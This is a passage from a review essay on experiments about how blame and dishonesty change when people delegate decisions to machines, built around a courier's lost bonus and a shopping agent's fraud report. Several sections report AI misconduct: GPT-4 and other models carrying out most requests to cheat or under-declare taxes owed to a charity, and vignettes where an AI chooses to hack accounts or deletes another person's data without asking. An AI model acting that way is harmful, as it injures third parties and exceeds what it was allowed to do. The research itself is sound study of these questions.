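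Participants did not behave as if delegating to a machine would protect them from punishment. In the machine group 56.2% delegated, compared with 46.1% in the human group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.28). Those who delegated mostly thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which is a legitimate reason to let someone else's answers count. In Zurich the threat of punishment had more than tripled the rate of delegation, but participants here had much less punishment to avoid.

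### Taking a machine's advice

In Case A the software only prepares the decision, and the supervisor approves it. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, studied people who made the final decision after receiving advice. They asked 60 decision-makers to choose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 points while 40 went to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read a text, written by either a person or GPT-4, urging them to be selfish or generous, while others read nothing.

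A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. Each evaluator had 70 points and could spend up to 20 on punishment. Each point spent took three points from the decision-maker. The evaluators knew what the advice recommended and whether a person or an AI had written it, but didn't read it.

Advice to be selfish partly excused selfish decision-makers. Evaluators spent an average of 4.34 points on punishing those who had received such advice, about a fifth less than the 5.41 points they spent on punishing those who had received no advice. They spent 6.12 points if the decision-maker had ignored advice to be generous.

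The source of the advice made no detectable difference. Evaluators spent 4.33 points on people who followed selfish advice from an AI and 4.35 on those who followed it from a person. The estimate is precise. Its 95% confidence interval excludes a difference of more than about a third of a point in either direction, which would have changed the decision-maker's pay by about 4 pence.

The evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser on a scale from 0 to 100. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, they assigned 37.8 to a human adviser and 35.7 to an AI. So they held people who followed an AI slightly more responsible but did not punish them more. Leib and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. For example, punishment cost the evaluators money, and they could punish only the decision-maker, which may have drawn their attention away from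 the adviser. The simplest explanation they offer, that a gap of two points out of 100 is too small to affect what people will pay for, seems sufficient.

This experiment suggests that if a manager cuts bonuses because software recommended it, the public may excuse him only a little, about as much as if a consultant had recommended it. The experiment is less informative about the supervisor in Case A, because its decision-makers understood exactly what they were choosing and kept the money themselves, while she saw 140 plausible names and gained nothing from the courier's loss.

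### Less anger at the company, more at the operator

These experiments had one or two possible culprits. A real pay error usually involves more, and people may blame the wrong one. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several high-profile accidents in complex automated systems and their media coverage, and argued that responsibility can fall on someone who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, a professional network of ethnographers, summarises the comparison by saying that the human operator nearest to the failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system instead.

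The supervisor in Case A could easily become a crumple zone, because she is the obvious scapegoat for the software's failure. If the firm reprimands her, it will have someone to blame and will seem to have fixed the problem, but the software will keep losing scans.

Elish's examples show that this can happen, but not how often, since famous accidents are not a random sample. Feier and colleagues, however, cite experiments in which people who monitored an AI system received less blame for wrongdoing than people who worked without one. The monitor may be a scapegoat in some cases and partly protected in others. How much blame she receives probably depends on how much the public thinks she could have done. Someone who pictures the supervisor ignoring a red warning light will judge her differently from someone who pictures her looking at 140 totals with no scans attached.

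Blame can also weaken without shifting to someone else. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, which the researchers call an algorithmic outrage deficit. They argue that outrage depends on motive, and that people don't think of a machine as wanting to keep women out. Ignorance of the technology doesn't seem to explain the deficit. In a study of more than 150 technology workers in Norway, those who reported knowing more about AI were still less outraged by the algorithm. Outrage was greater when participants learned that male programmers at a company known for sexist practices had created the algorithm, presumably because this suggested a human motive.

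Bigman and colleagues found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by its algorithm than for discrimination by a person. They also gave companies less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did. If the same is true of pay, a firm whose software underpays women would face less anger than a firm whose managers do, even if the women lost the same amount, and the women would find it harder to get support for a complaint.

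The finding about motives may not be stable, however. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 participants, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so the contradiction is not a disagreement between rival research groups. Both projects could be right that perceived motive shapes people's reactions. People's assumptions about an algorithm's motives would then depend on how someone describes it to them, and there may be no general answer to whether machines provoke less outrage.

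### The instruction and the cast

In Case B the shopper gave his agent a vague instruction, and it chose to file a fraud report. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how far such a choice by the AI affects blame. Their participants in Britain and the United States read short stories in which hacked bank accounts led to financial losses. In some, one party told another to make money by hacking. In others, the instruction was only to make money, and the party that received it decided to hack. Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person carried it out. Participants rated each party separately, from 0 to 100. The average ratings for blame were:

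| Instruction | Who instructed whom | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking | Person instructed AI | 87 | 47 |
| Make money by hacking | AI instructed person | 57 | 87 |
| Make money | Person instructed AI | 50 | 74 |
| Make money | AI instructed person | 26 | 94 |

Blame depended heavily on the instruction. A delegator who specified the crime received far more blame than the AI that committed it, but a delegator who specified only the goal received less. Ratings changed little in a further version where the AI also chose its own goal. People also blamed a human more than an AI in the same position. An AI that came up with the hacking itself scored 74, and a person who did so scored 94.

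The shopper's instruction to deal with whatever came up is closer to "make money" than to "make money by hacking". Based on these results, people would tend to blame the agent more than the shopper for the seller's loss of 600 euros. That would not help the seller, since the agent has no money. But people might judge both the shopper and the agent more mildly than in the study, because reporting a suspected fraud is usually reasonable, while hacking a bank is plainly wrong. The comparison is also limited because the participants were only rating a story and had no money at stake.

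Blame for the delegator also depended on who else was in the story. Carro and Lagnado added the company that had developed the AI and had skipped the security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants thought this company had played a large part in causing the losses. They rated the AI much as before, but they now blamed the delegator less, although in this version he had also left the AI unsupervised. When Carro and Lagnado instead described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out, average blame for the delegator fell from 50 to 28. His conduct had not changed at all. (The comparison is between separate groups of participants, who read slightly different stories.)

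This looks like the problem of many hands, except that one of the extra hands was only a more detailed description of the same machine. It suggests an unattractive strategy for an employer, which is to reduce its own blame by describing an error in more detail. Instead of "Our software got your bonus wrong", which blames one product that the firm chose, the employer could say "The scanner data, the import module and the vendor's rules engine produced an inconsistent total". Both may describe the same event, but the second could leave the firm with less blame because it spreads it over more parties.

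It is also awkward for philosophers who think that practices of blame determine who is responsible. If they took these ratings at face value, they would have to say that a delegator becomes less responsible when someone draws a more detailed diagram of his software. They can reasonably reply that a practice of blame includes correcting people's first reactions when those depend on something irrelevant. But then such experiments cannot settle who is responsible, even on their view.

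### What mock jurors do with the machine's share

People can say that a machine is 40% to blame, but a court can't collect 40% of the damages from it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, investigated where that share goes when it has to go somewhere else. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each of them two of four stories in which someone loses $100,000. Two of the stories concern lost earnings:

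- **A cancelled book deal.** An author emails his unpublished novel to a friend, who is an editor. The editor uploads it to an AI system and asks it to write feedback. The company behind the system trains the AI on the upload, the AI later reproduces long passages for other users, and the publisher cancels the deal.
- **Deleted shop records.** The owner of an online electronics shop shares a server with a neighbour who runs a restaurant. The neighbour asks an AI system to fix his slow website. The server is full, so the AI deletes old data without asking, and most of that data belongs to the shop.

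In the terms used so far, the editor and the neighbour are delegators, the company that developed and runs the AI system is the maker, and the author and the shop owner are affected persons.

The jurors first divided the fault, in percentages, among the affected person, the maker, the delegator and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. They did so more often in the two stories about lost earnings (40% of answers for the book deal and 37% for the shop) than in the other two (16% and 10%), where the AI system had not clearly contributed to the harm.

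These jurors do not seem to have confused the AI with a person. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants how far they thought the AI systems they use can plan, exercise self-control, or feel pleasure and pain. The answers were at most weakly related to how much fault participants gave the AI. In some of their comments, jurors treated it more like a careless contractor. One juror gave it 65% of the fault for the shop's losses because it had deleted important data without checking with anyone.

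Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide 100% of the fault among the other three. The researchers call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share ends up with the delegator or the affected person. By one calculation this happened in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, and by another in 27%. Both calculations use the same answers but different assumptions about what the jurors should have done with the AI's share.

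Three jurors who gave identical answers about the book deal at first illustrate the difference:

| | Author | Maker | Editor | AI system | Leakage if the maker should absorb the AI's share? | Leakage if all shares should grow in proportion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | | |
| Juror 1, later | 10% | 55% | 35% | | No | No |
| Juror 2, later | 12% | 47% | 41% | | Yes | No |
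| Juror 3, later | 25% | 30% | 45% | | Yes | Yes |

The higher figure assumes that the maker should absorb the AI's whole share of the blame, much as an employer answers for an employee. Juror 1 assigned blame this way. Juror 2 gave the maker only seven of the AI's fifteen points, so the other eight count as leakage. On this assumption, blame leaked in 71 of 97 answers. The leaked blame went to the delegator alone in 31, to the affected person alone in 23, and to both in 17.

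The lower figure is based on the assumption that removing the AI should not change the ratios among the other parties' shares. If the AI had a% of the fault, a party with s% should now have 100s ÷ (100 − a)%. With the AI's 15% gone, the author's 10% becomes 11.8%, the maker's 40% becomes 47.1% and the editor's 35% becomes 41.2%. Juror 2 gave these figures, rounded, so no blame leaked. Juror 3 raised the author's and the editor's shares by more than this and cut the maker's. On this assumption, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers. Two jurors had given the AI all the fault, so there were no ratios to preserve. Both calculations ignore very small changes.

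The 27% is the better estimate of how often jurors turned against the affected person or the delegator. The 73% includes jurors who only spread the AI's share evenly over the existing ones, which counts as leakage only if one already believes that the maker should answer for everything the AI does. There are good arguments for that belief, but the jurors' answers are not evidence for it. The proportional standard can still hurt the person who lost the money, because many courts deduct the victim's share of the fault from the damages. Under that rule, Juror 2's revision would cost the author $2,000 and Juror 3's would cost him $15,000, in each case because the juror had first assigned some of the blame to a machine.

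Even the 27% may be too high. People sometimes change their minds when they answer a question twice, and Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that answered again with the AI still on the list. They did remind participants of their earlier answers, which should have reduced accidental changes. Some of the jurors may have had good reasons for their revisions. The participants were online volunteers with university degrees who decided alone, whereas a real jury would have argued first.

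A more important limit for the courier and the seller is that the affected people in all four stories had contributed to their own losses. The shop owner, for example, had ignored two emails recommending backups, and jurors put 41% of the fault on him on average once they could no longer blame the AI. The courier and the seller did nothing comparable. Under proportional scaling, a person who starts with no fault still has none at the end, however much the jurors blamed the AI. Some jurors might look for fault where there was none before, and say that the courier should have kept his own count of deliveries, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test this.

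Ordinary people also seem to distinguish between who is to blame and who should pay. In a survey that Nguyen and colleagues cite, people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. Someone might therefore hold the shopper partly responsible for the seller's losses and still think the company that developed his agent should pay for most of them.

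### Why the results differ

In experiments by Feier and colleagues and by Leib and colleagues, people who involved a machine were treated more mildly than people who acted alone. Neither experiment established a difference between involving a machine and involving another person, and only Leib and colleagues had enough data to rule out a sizeable one. The results therefore conflict much less than they seem to, even though Feier and colleagues appear to have found that machines protect a delegator better than people do, and Leib and colleagues that AI and human advisers protect equally.

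Following a human's advice to be selfish partly excused people in one experiment, but relying on a human agent's wrong answer hardly excused them at all in the other. This may be because the adviser had encouraged the bad decision, whereas the agent had only solved a puzzle badly. The Zurich delegators, who benefited most from human involvement, had delegates who chose the unfair split deliberately. People may shift blame to another person mainly when that person intended the result. If so, delegating to software that makes accidental errors should protect an employer less than hiring a ruthless manager would.

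Whom people punish also depends on whether they have another target. The receivers in Zurich could take money from the delegate as well as the delegator, and they mostly did. Feier and colleagues and Leib and colleagues let people adjust only one person's pay. A machine has no pay to lose, so in this respect it resembles the die in the Zurich experiment. When the die decided, most of the punishment stayed with the delegator and some of it disappeared. The machine's maker is also a possible target, but neither Feier and colleagues nor Leib and colleagues let anyone punish a maker. That is a serious omission for Case B, in which the AI company has far more money than the shopper.

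The method of measurement also affects the results. Mock jurors had to make their percentages add up to 100, so taking the AI off the list was bound to raise somebody else's share. Carro and Lagnado used separate ratings, which could all be high at once, and still found that adding parties reduced the blame for the delegator. The dilution of blame therefore does not come only from making the percentages add up to 100. But people give up nothing when they rate a hypothetical story, and Leib and colleagues found that a small difference in evaluators' ratings need not lead to any difference in punishment. The studies also asked different people to judge. Feier and colleagues asked people whose own pay was at stake, while Leib and colleagues asked bystanders who knew that a charity had missed out. Someone who has lost wages may care less about who advised whom.

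Because the experiments differ in several of these respects, comparing them cannot show which one matters most. Bartling and Fischbacher's game would allow a cleaner test. A could delegate either to B or to a program, written by another participant, that picks the unfair split as often as B does. The receivers could then take points from the programmer too. If they took fewer points in total when the program was unfair, using a program would reduce blame, as using the die did. If they took as many points but more of them from the programmer, it would shift blame to the programmer.

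## Do people treat others' money differently when a machine decides?

Long before the courier in Case A lost his bonus, the operations director decided to let software work out the couriers' pay and chose what the software should do. Researchers have studied both kinds of choice in experiments with real money. They tested whether people would rather leave decisions about someone else's money to a machine or to another person, and whether people become more selfish or dishonest once a machine is involved.

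### Who delegates?

Early evidence suggested that people avoid machines when somebody else's pay is at stake. In *Rage against the machine* (Gogoll and Uhl, 2018), participants could delegate a decision that affected a third party. They played a trust game, in which one player hands money to another and relies on them to return some of it. According to *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018), an early version of the paper reported that 26.5% delegated to a computer and 73.5% to a human, although the algorithm exactly copied how people had played an earlier game. Impartial observers who could reward or punish the participants were kinder to those who had chosen a human, whatever the result. Neither distrust of the machine nor a belief that it was less useful explained the pattern, so Gogoll and Uhl suggest that people may simply dislike using machines for moral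 decisions.

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found the opposite in two studies with 5,639 participants. Each participant faced a choice between two donations. The preselected option was $5 for a mosquito net for one child, and the alternative was $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could choose themselves or delegate. Some could delegate to an AI and others to another participant, and nobody learned anything about how well the delegate would decide. The choice didn't affect participants' own pay, and those who delegated would never find out which charity got the money. When the donations were real, Hüholt and Szech paid them out for one participant in ten. The shares who delegated were:

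| Version of the choice | Delegated to an AI | Delegated to a person |
|---|---|---|
| First study: which donation to make | 17.7% | 4.5% |
| First study: which donation to destroy | 16.2% | 9.0% |
| Second study: real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Second study: hypothetical donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |

The 800 participants in the first study were mostly students at a technical university, while the second study used broader samples of Germans and Americans.

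The "destroy" version presented the same dilemma as a loss, in which one of two donation vouchers had to be destroyed. Earlier research had found that people delegate more when every option is bad, so Hüholt and Szech expected more delegation in this version, especially to the AI. The framing made no significant difference. The number of participants who delegated to a person doubled, but only from about 9 to 18, which could be chance.

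Making the donation real instead of hypothetical had a larger effect, widening the AI's lead over another participant in delegation rates from 5 percentage points to 14. Delegation to the AI rose by about 4 points, as Hüholt and Szech had predicted, but delegation to another participant also fell by about 5, which they had not predicted. Some of the gap may therefore reflect reluctance to leave a real donation to a stranger rather than eagerness to leave it to a machine.

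### Thinking well of the AI

Hüholt and Szech argue that people raise their opinion of AI to justify delegating to it. After making their decision, participants in the second study rated three statements, such as "AI can make good moral decisions", from 1 to 5. Those who could delegate to an AI gave an average rating of 2.81 if the donation was real and 2.63 if it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate to a person gave an average of 2.47 in both cases. Participants were randomly assigned to these groups, so their earlier opinions of AI can't explain the difference. Hüholt and Szech argue that a real moral decision is a burden, so people who could pass it to an AI had a motive to believe the AI could make it well.

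There is also a more innocent explanation. Participants knew almost nothing about the AI except that researchers were willing to let it allocate real donations, which they could reasonably have taken as a sign of quality. A hypothetical question gives no such sign. The change was also only 0.18 points, and every average was below the midpoint of 3, so participants on the whole still doubted that AI was good at such decisions.

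People in the first study also gave their reasons for delegating. Of the 68 who delegated to the AI, 30 said it would make a better decision and 13 said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the 27 who delegated to a person, only one expected a better decision, while 12 wanted to hand over responsibility. The extra delegation to the AI therefore came mostly from people who said it would decide better, not from people who said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Their answers don't show whether they believed this or used it as an excuse.

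### Why the two findings differ

Part of the conflict may come from the options participants had. Gogoll and Uhl's participants chose between a person and a machine, while Hüholt and Szech's chose between deciding themselves and a single delegate. Suppose that, of 100 people, 30 are happy to let an AI decide, and the other 70 want to decide for themselves but would pick a person if they had to delegate. Given a choice between an AI and their own judgement, 30 choose the AI, as in Hüholt and Szech's second study with real donations. If the choice is between an AI and another person, 70 choose the person, which is close to the 73.5% in Gogoll and Uhl's early version. The same population can therefore show both widespread dislike of machines and considerable demand for them.

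The task matters too. In a trust game a delegate has to treat another player decently, whereas choosing between mosquito nets and vitamins looks more like a calculation, which people might expect a computer to do well. The information participants had about performance also fits this explanation. Gogoll and Uhl's algorithm copied human play, so participants had no reason to expect better decisions from it. Hüholt and Szech's participants could make their own assumptions about how well the algorithm would perform. Feier and colleagues showed people that their algorithm made as many mistakes as humans did, and found no significant preference for either.

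Finally, Hüholt and Szech hid the outcome from participants who delegated, and nobody could punish them, while Gogoll and Uhl's participants faced observers with power over their pay. Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Like the participants who delegated in Hüholt and Szech's experiment, the director in Case A may never have to face the result of her choice, because she may never learn who lost money unless a courier complains.

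### What people tell the machine to do

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied what people do when a vague instruction to a machine can earn them money they aren't entitled to. Participants watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so an honest person could expect about 35 cents, while someone who reported a six every time would get 60. The extra money came from the researchers, and no other participant lost anything.

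Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had to let a machine report for them and gave it instructions in one of three ways:

| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Machine with rules | Specified which number to report for each of the six results | about 75% |
| Machine with training data | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of example reports | about 50% |
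| Machine with a goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, whichever kind of instruction was available, and their honesty rates were almost the same as when delegation was required.

Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they can profit without telling the machine to lie, because they can then avoid seeing themselves as liars. This fits the order of the results, but it doesn't explain why honesty fell by 20 points even when people had to spell out every false report. The researchers had not expected that fall.

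But the percentages probably exaggerate the differences between the machines. Only one of the dial's seven settings produced honest reports, so people who set it without thinking would have counted as honest 14% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. With three sets of training data to choose from, careless choices would have been honest a third of the time. Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because the main results also hold for the numbers that participants or their machines reported. Careless choices would also have led only about a sixth of those who cheated with the dial to cheat as much as possible, but at least a third did, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development press release about the study.

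### "Profit" or "cheating"

Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025), in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, gave all 788 participants the same kind of dial and the same die-roll task, again at the researchers' expense. Half the participants could see a table of what the algorithm would report at each setting for ten example rolls. Independently of this, half had a dial that ran from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating", while the rest had one that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

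The table had no detectable effect on how honestly participants set the algorithm. On a scale from 1 (fully honest) to 7 (fully dishonest), the average setting was 4.28 with the table and 4.09 without it. Participants who saw the table tried 7.5 settings on average, compared with 2.8 for those who didn't, and predicted their payments more accurately. Apparently they understood what the algorithm would do and told it to cheat anyway. So uncertainty about what a machine will do isn't the only reason people cheat through it.

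Replacing the neutral labels with moral ones reduced cheating. The average setting fell from 4.80 to 3.56, the share of participants who chose complete honesty rose from 11% to 30%, and the share who chose the maximum fell from 31% to 20%. An honest participant earned 35 pence, while the average payment was 51 pence with the neutral labels and 46 pence with the moral ones, so the moral labels reduced the unearned money by about a third.

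In the dial experiment by Köbis and colleagues, the word "cheating" may have made people face something they already knew was wrong, or they may have learned from the label that it was wrong. Participants who saw neutral labels thought a high setting was more permissible. Someone who sees "maximize profit" on a dial in a paid online task might sincerely think the researchers have no objection. If so, some of the apparent dishonesty in the experiment was a misunderstanding. But a misunderstanding can't explain the one-fifth of participants who turned a dial all the way to "maximize cheating".

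Suppose the software in Case A had a setting that controlled how readily it deleted possible duplicate scans. The maker could label the high end "minimize overpayment" or "withhold bonuses that couriers may have earned". On this evidence, the director would probably choose a lower setting under the second label, even if the manual explained the program equally well in both cases.

### Agents that refuse

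Köbis and colleagues also asked 390 participants to write instructions in ordinary language for the die-roll task, both for a human agent and for a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots). Participants described about a quarter of the instructions as asking for some cheating. What they asked of machines did not differ significantly from what they asked of humans.

Another 975 people acted as the human agents and could earn a bonus for following their instructions. According to the Max Planck Institute, they carried out 42% of the requests for maximum cheating, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. The gap remained when each type of agent received instructions meant for the other, so the difference came from the agents rather than the wording of the requests.

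In a version closer to real life, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. They owed a 35% tax on it, which went to the Red Cross, so a charity lost money when they declared too little. On average, participants wanted a human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and a machine to declare 82.9%. If the agents had done what people wanted, the Red Cross would have received $29.75 per $100 earned through human agents and $29.02 through machines, compared with $35.00 under full honesty. The 73-cent difference is statistically significant but small beside the $5.25 that people were willing to withhold even through a human. The agents' behaviour again differed more than people's wishes did. Humans followed 26% of the requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 followed 61%.

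The other models tested, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also mostly obeyed. All four date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. Köbis and colleagues reduced compliance by adding warnings, but a general reminder about fairness reduced it less than an explicit ban on misreporting in the particular task. A developer can't easily write such a ban in advance for every task a customer might think of.

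If the director wanted to save money by losing scans, she would once have had to ask a clerk to throw them away. At the rates in these experiments, most clerks would have refused. The courier loses that protection when software replaces the clerk, even if the director is no more dishonest than before. Delegators may also look for agents that won't refuse. Köbis and colleagues found that people choosing between agents based on their past reports preferred dishonest ones, and chose completely dishonest machines more often than completely dishonest humans.

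### Sharing the decision

People who delegate a decision often keep part of it, as the supervisor does when she approves the bonus list. Kirchkamp and Strobel studied shared decisions with a dictator game, in which one player divides money and the recipient has no say. The decision-maker could give everyone 10 euros or selfishly take 12 and leave the recipient 2. Some people decided alone, while others shared the decision with a person or a computer. In shared decisions, the recipient lost money only if both chose the selfish option. Participants knew that the computer chose selfishly as often as a human in an earlier session.

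Selfish choices were most common among people who shared the decision with another person, less common among those who shared it with a computer, and least common among those who decided alone, but none of these differences was significant. Participants' ratings of their own guilt did not differ significantly either. With about 61 active decision-makers in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 15 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that sharing the decision has no effect. The responsibility ratings are more informative. People who shared the decision with another person felt less responsible for the outcome than people who decided alone, by 14 points out of 100. Those who shared it with a computer felt about as responsible as those who shared it with a person.

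In the learning version of Case A, the clerks share the decision in a less obvious way, because the program learns from their corrections. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, examined whether people act differently when their choices are a small part of a machine's training data. Their participants made 30 choices about how to divide points with a recipient. One of these choices, picked at random, counted for real money. All 30 also trained an algorithm that made a 31st division, which was worth as much again. When the decision-maker could gain only at the recipient's expense, the shares of selfish choices were:

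| The participant's part in the training data | Whose money the algorithm divided | Selfish choices |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | The participant's own pair | 66% |
| All of it | Another pair | 69% |
| Half | Both pairs | 80% |
| 1% | The participant's own pair | 80% |

The participants in the second row had nothing to gain from how they trained the algorithm, yet they behaved much like those in the first row, so changes in the financial incentive probably didn't cause the increase to 80%. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that people felt less responsible when others also supplied data. Sharing the training with one other person had as much effect as sharing it with 99.

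But each group had only 29 to 34 decision-makers, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase from 66% to 80% runs from about 3 to 26 points. Diluted responsibility is also an incomplete explanation. However much of the training data they supplied, participants alone controlled the 30 choices, any of which could take real money from the recipient. If diluted responsibility made them more selfish, it did so even with payments for which they were solely responsible. And because Klockmann and colleagues did not include a version in which people's choices guided a human committee, the effect may be an instance of the problem of many hands and have little to do with machines.

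A machine might give people an excuse to share less money even when it decides nothing. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) let participants divide $10 with a recipient. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code, though this took longer. About 35% did so, and they gave the recipient significantly less than the others did.

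These participants chose to involve ChatGPT, so some may have already decided to keep the money and wanted cover. Tontrup and Sprigman point out that participants with a generous disposition, who would normally give more, were more likely to involve ChatGPT. They also ran a control condition in which an ordinary program replaced ChatGPT, to separate the effect of an AI from that of the procedure. This is a good reply to the suggestion that only selfish people used ChatGPT. It is less effective against self-selection by generous people, because a generous person who wants to keep the money just this once has the most guilt to avoid, and so the most reason to involve the AI.

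### When delegation helps

Newer results from the same kind of game suggest the opposite. RC Trust (2026), a German research centre, describes the first findings of a study by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis, which will eventually involve 3,200 participants. In a dictator game, people were more generous when they delegated to an AI than when they decided for themselves. In three other games, where both players make decisions and can benefit from cooperating, delegation made people less cooperative. In all four games, people were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money. Terrucha and Köbis put their participants in three situations: deciding for themselves, having to delegate, and choosing whether to delegate. Tontrup and Sprigman's participants could always choose whether to involve the AI. This difference may help explain the conflicting results, but RC Trust gives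 no effect sizes, so it is too early to tell how serious the conflict is.

Delegation could plausibly improve behaviour. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on how people and AI influence one another, discusses cooperation experiments in which delegating to a machine with limited freedom works as a commitment. People settle on a strategy beforehand and can't abandon it in anger when another player disappoints them. A fixed bonus rule can protect a courier in the same way. If the director sets the threshold at 900 deliveries in January, a supervisor who falls out with the courier in June can't raise it to 950 for him alone. The commitment helps only if the rule is good, though, because the software will apply a bad rule just as reliably.

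Delegating to a machine probably doesn't lower the standard others hold the delegator to. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate 11 ways of dividing £10 with a recipient. Half the participants read that a person had made the division, and half that a language model had made it on a person's behalf. Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what people think others approve of. Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate, but participants rated eight of the 11 splits as less appropriate when a language model had made them.

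Niszczota and Antoniou emphasise that the ratings fell more for selfish splits than for generous ones. However, on a scale from −1 to 1, the rating for an equal split also fell by 0.20, almost as much as the largest fall, 0.21 for giving the recipient £4. An equal split isn't greedy, so people seem partly to object to letting a machine decide at all, much as Gogoll and Uhl's observers did. In a second experiment, American participants thought it more acceptable to refuse an offer from a language model than the same offer from a person. Greed can't explain this difference either, because it appeared mainly in offers of more than half the money.

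### The instruction matters more than the machine

When the form of the instruction was the same, people asked a language model for about as much cheating as they asked of a human in the die-roll task, and only slightly more in the tax task. Changing the instruction had much larger effects. The steep fall in honesty between rules and the profit dial partly reflects how Köbis and colleagues counted honest choices, so the better evidence is Engelmann and colleagues' change of labels, which nearly tripled the share of fully honest participants without altering what the algorithm did. Delegators therefore seem to be influenced most by whether they can benefit from a wrong without having to ask for it explicitly. The machine matters mainly because it is less likely than a person to refuse. Dilution of responsibility may also matter, but the evidence for it comes from much smaller groups.

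These experiments fit Case A better than Case B. The firm keeps whatever it fails to pay, so its director has a motive to choose a convenient goal and not ask how the software reaches it. But nobody knows whether people who would take 25 cents from a research budget would take 600 euros from a courier they might meet in the yard. The shopper in Case B gains nothing from the false fraud report, so experiments on cheating for profit can't explain his conduct. His instruction to deal with whatever came up was at least as vague as the dial, but his fault was probably carelessness, which none of these experiments measured.

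Köbis and colleagues recommend always giving people the option not to delegate, since 74% of participants in the language-model experiments said they would rather do the task themselves in future. Working without delegation is easier for someone reporting ten die rolls than for a firm with 126,000 scans a month. An easier remedy would be to describe each setting by its effect on people. However, the maker usually writes those descriptions, and a company that sells payroll software has little reason to describe a setting as withholding wages.

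## Can a human overseer catch the errors?

The supervisor in Case A approved a list of 140 names with the wrong number beside one of them. Her approval was the last chance to correct the maker's and the director's mistakes before payday. Whether a supervisor can catch such errors depends heavily on the conditions she works in.

### What an overseer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, adopts four conditions for effective oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the decision, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. EDPS also stresses time and training. For a bonus list, this comes to roughly five things, and the supervisor could lack any of them:

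- Information that doesn't come from the machine. She sees the total of 892 but not the scans or the courier's route.
- Time. If she has an hour for 140 names, she can spend about 26 seconds on each. Counting 900 scans at one per second takes 15 minutes, so recounting everyone would take 35 hours.
- Competence. To question the learning version of the software, she has to know that many quick scans at one address are normal in a block of flats.
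- Authority to overrule. The payroll system may let her approve the whole list or send it back, but not change one courier's total.
- A reason to use that authority. If she holds up the list, 140 people get their bonuses late. If she misses an underpayment, the firm saves 600 euros.

Formal authority to overrule an algorithm is of little use without the time, training, guidance and management support to exercise it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could overrule it. But according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overruling because they feared scrutiny from above.

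An overseer with no information beyond what the machine used is likely to make the same mistakes. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict American pupils' results in a maths test from short profiles, and offered up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction. Some participants could adjust the recommendations they received from a statistical model or another person. Their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. When a recommendation had a large error, they were less likely to change it and tended to make smaller changes. A likely reason is that they had only the profile the model had used. If an excellent pupil has a weak-looking profile, it misleads both the model and the person checking the model's prediction.

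People do much better when they can compare the output with its source. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

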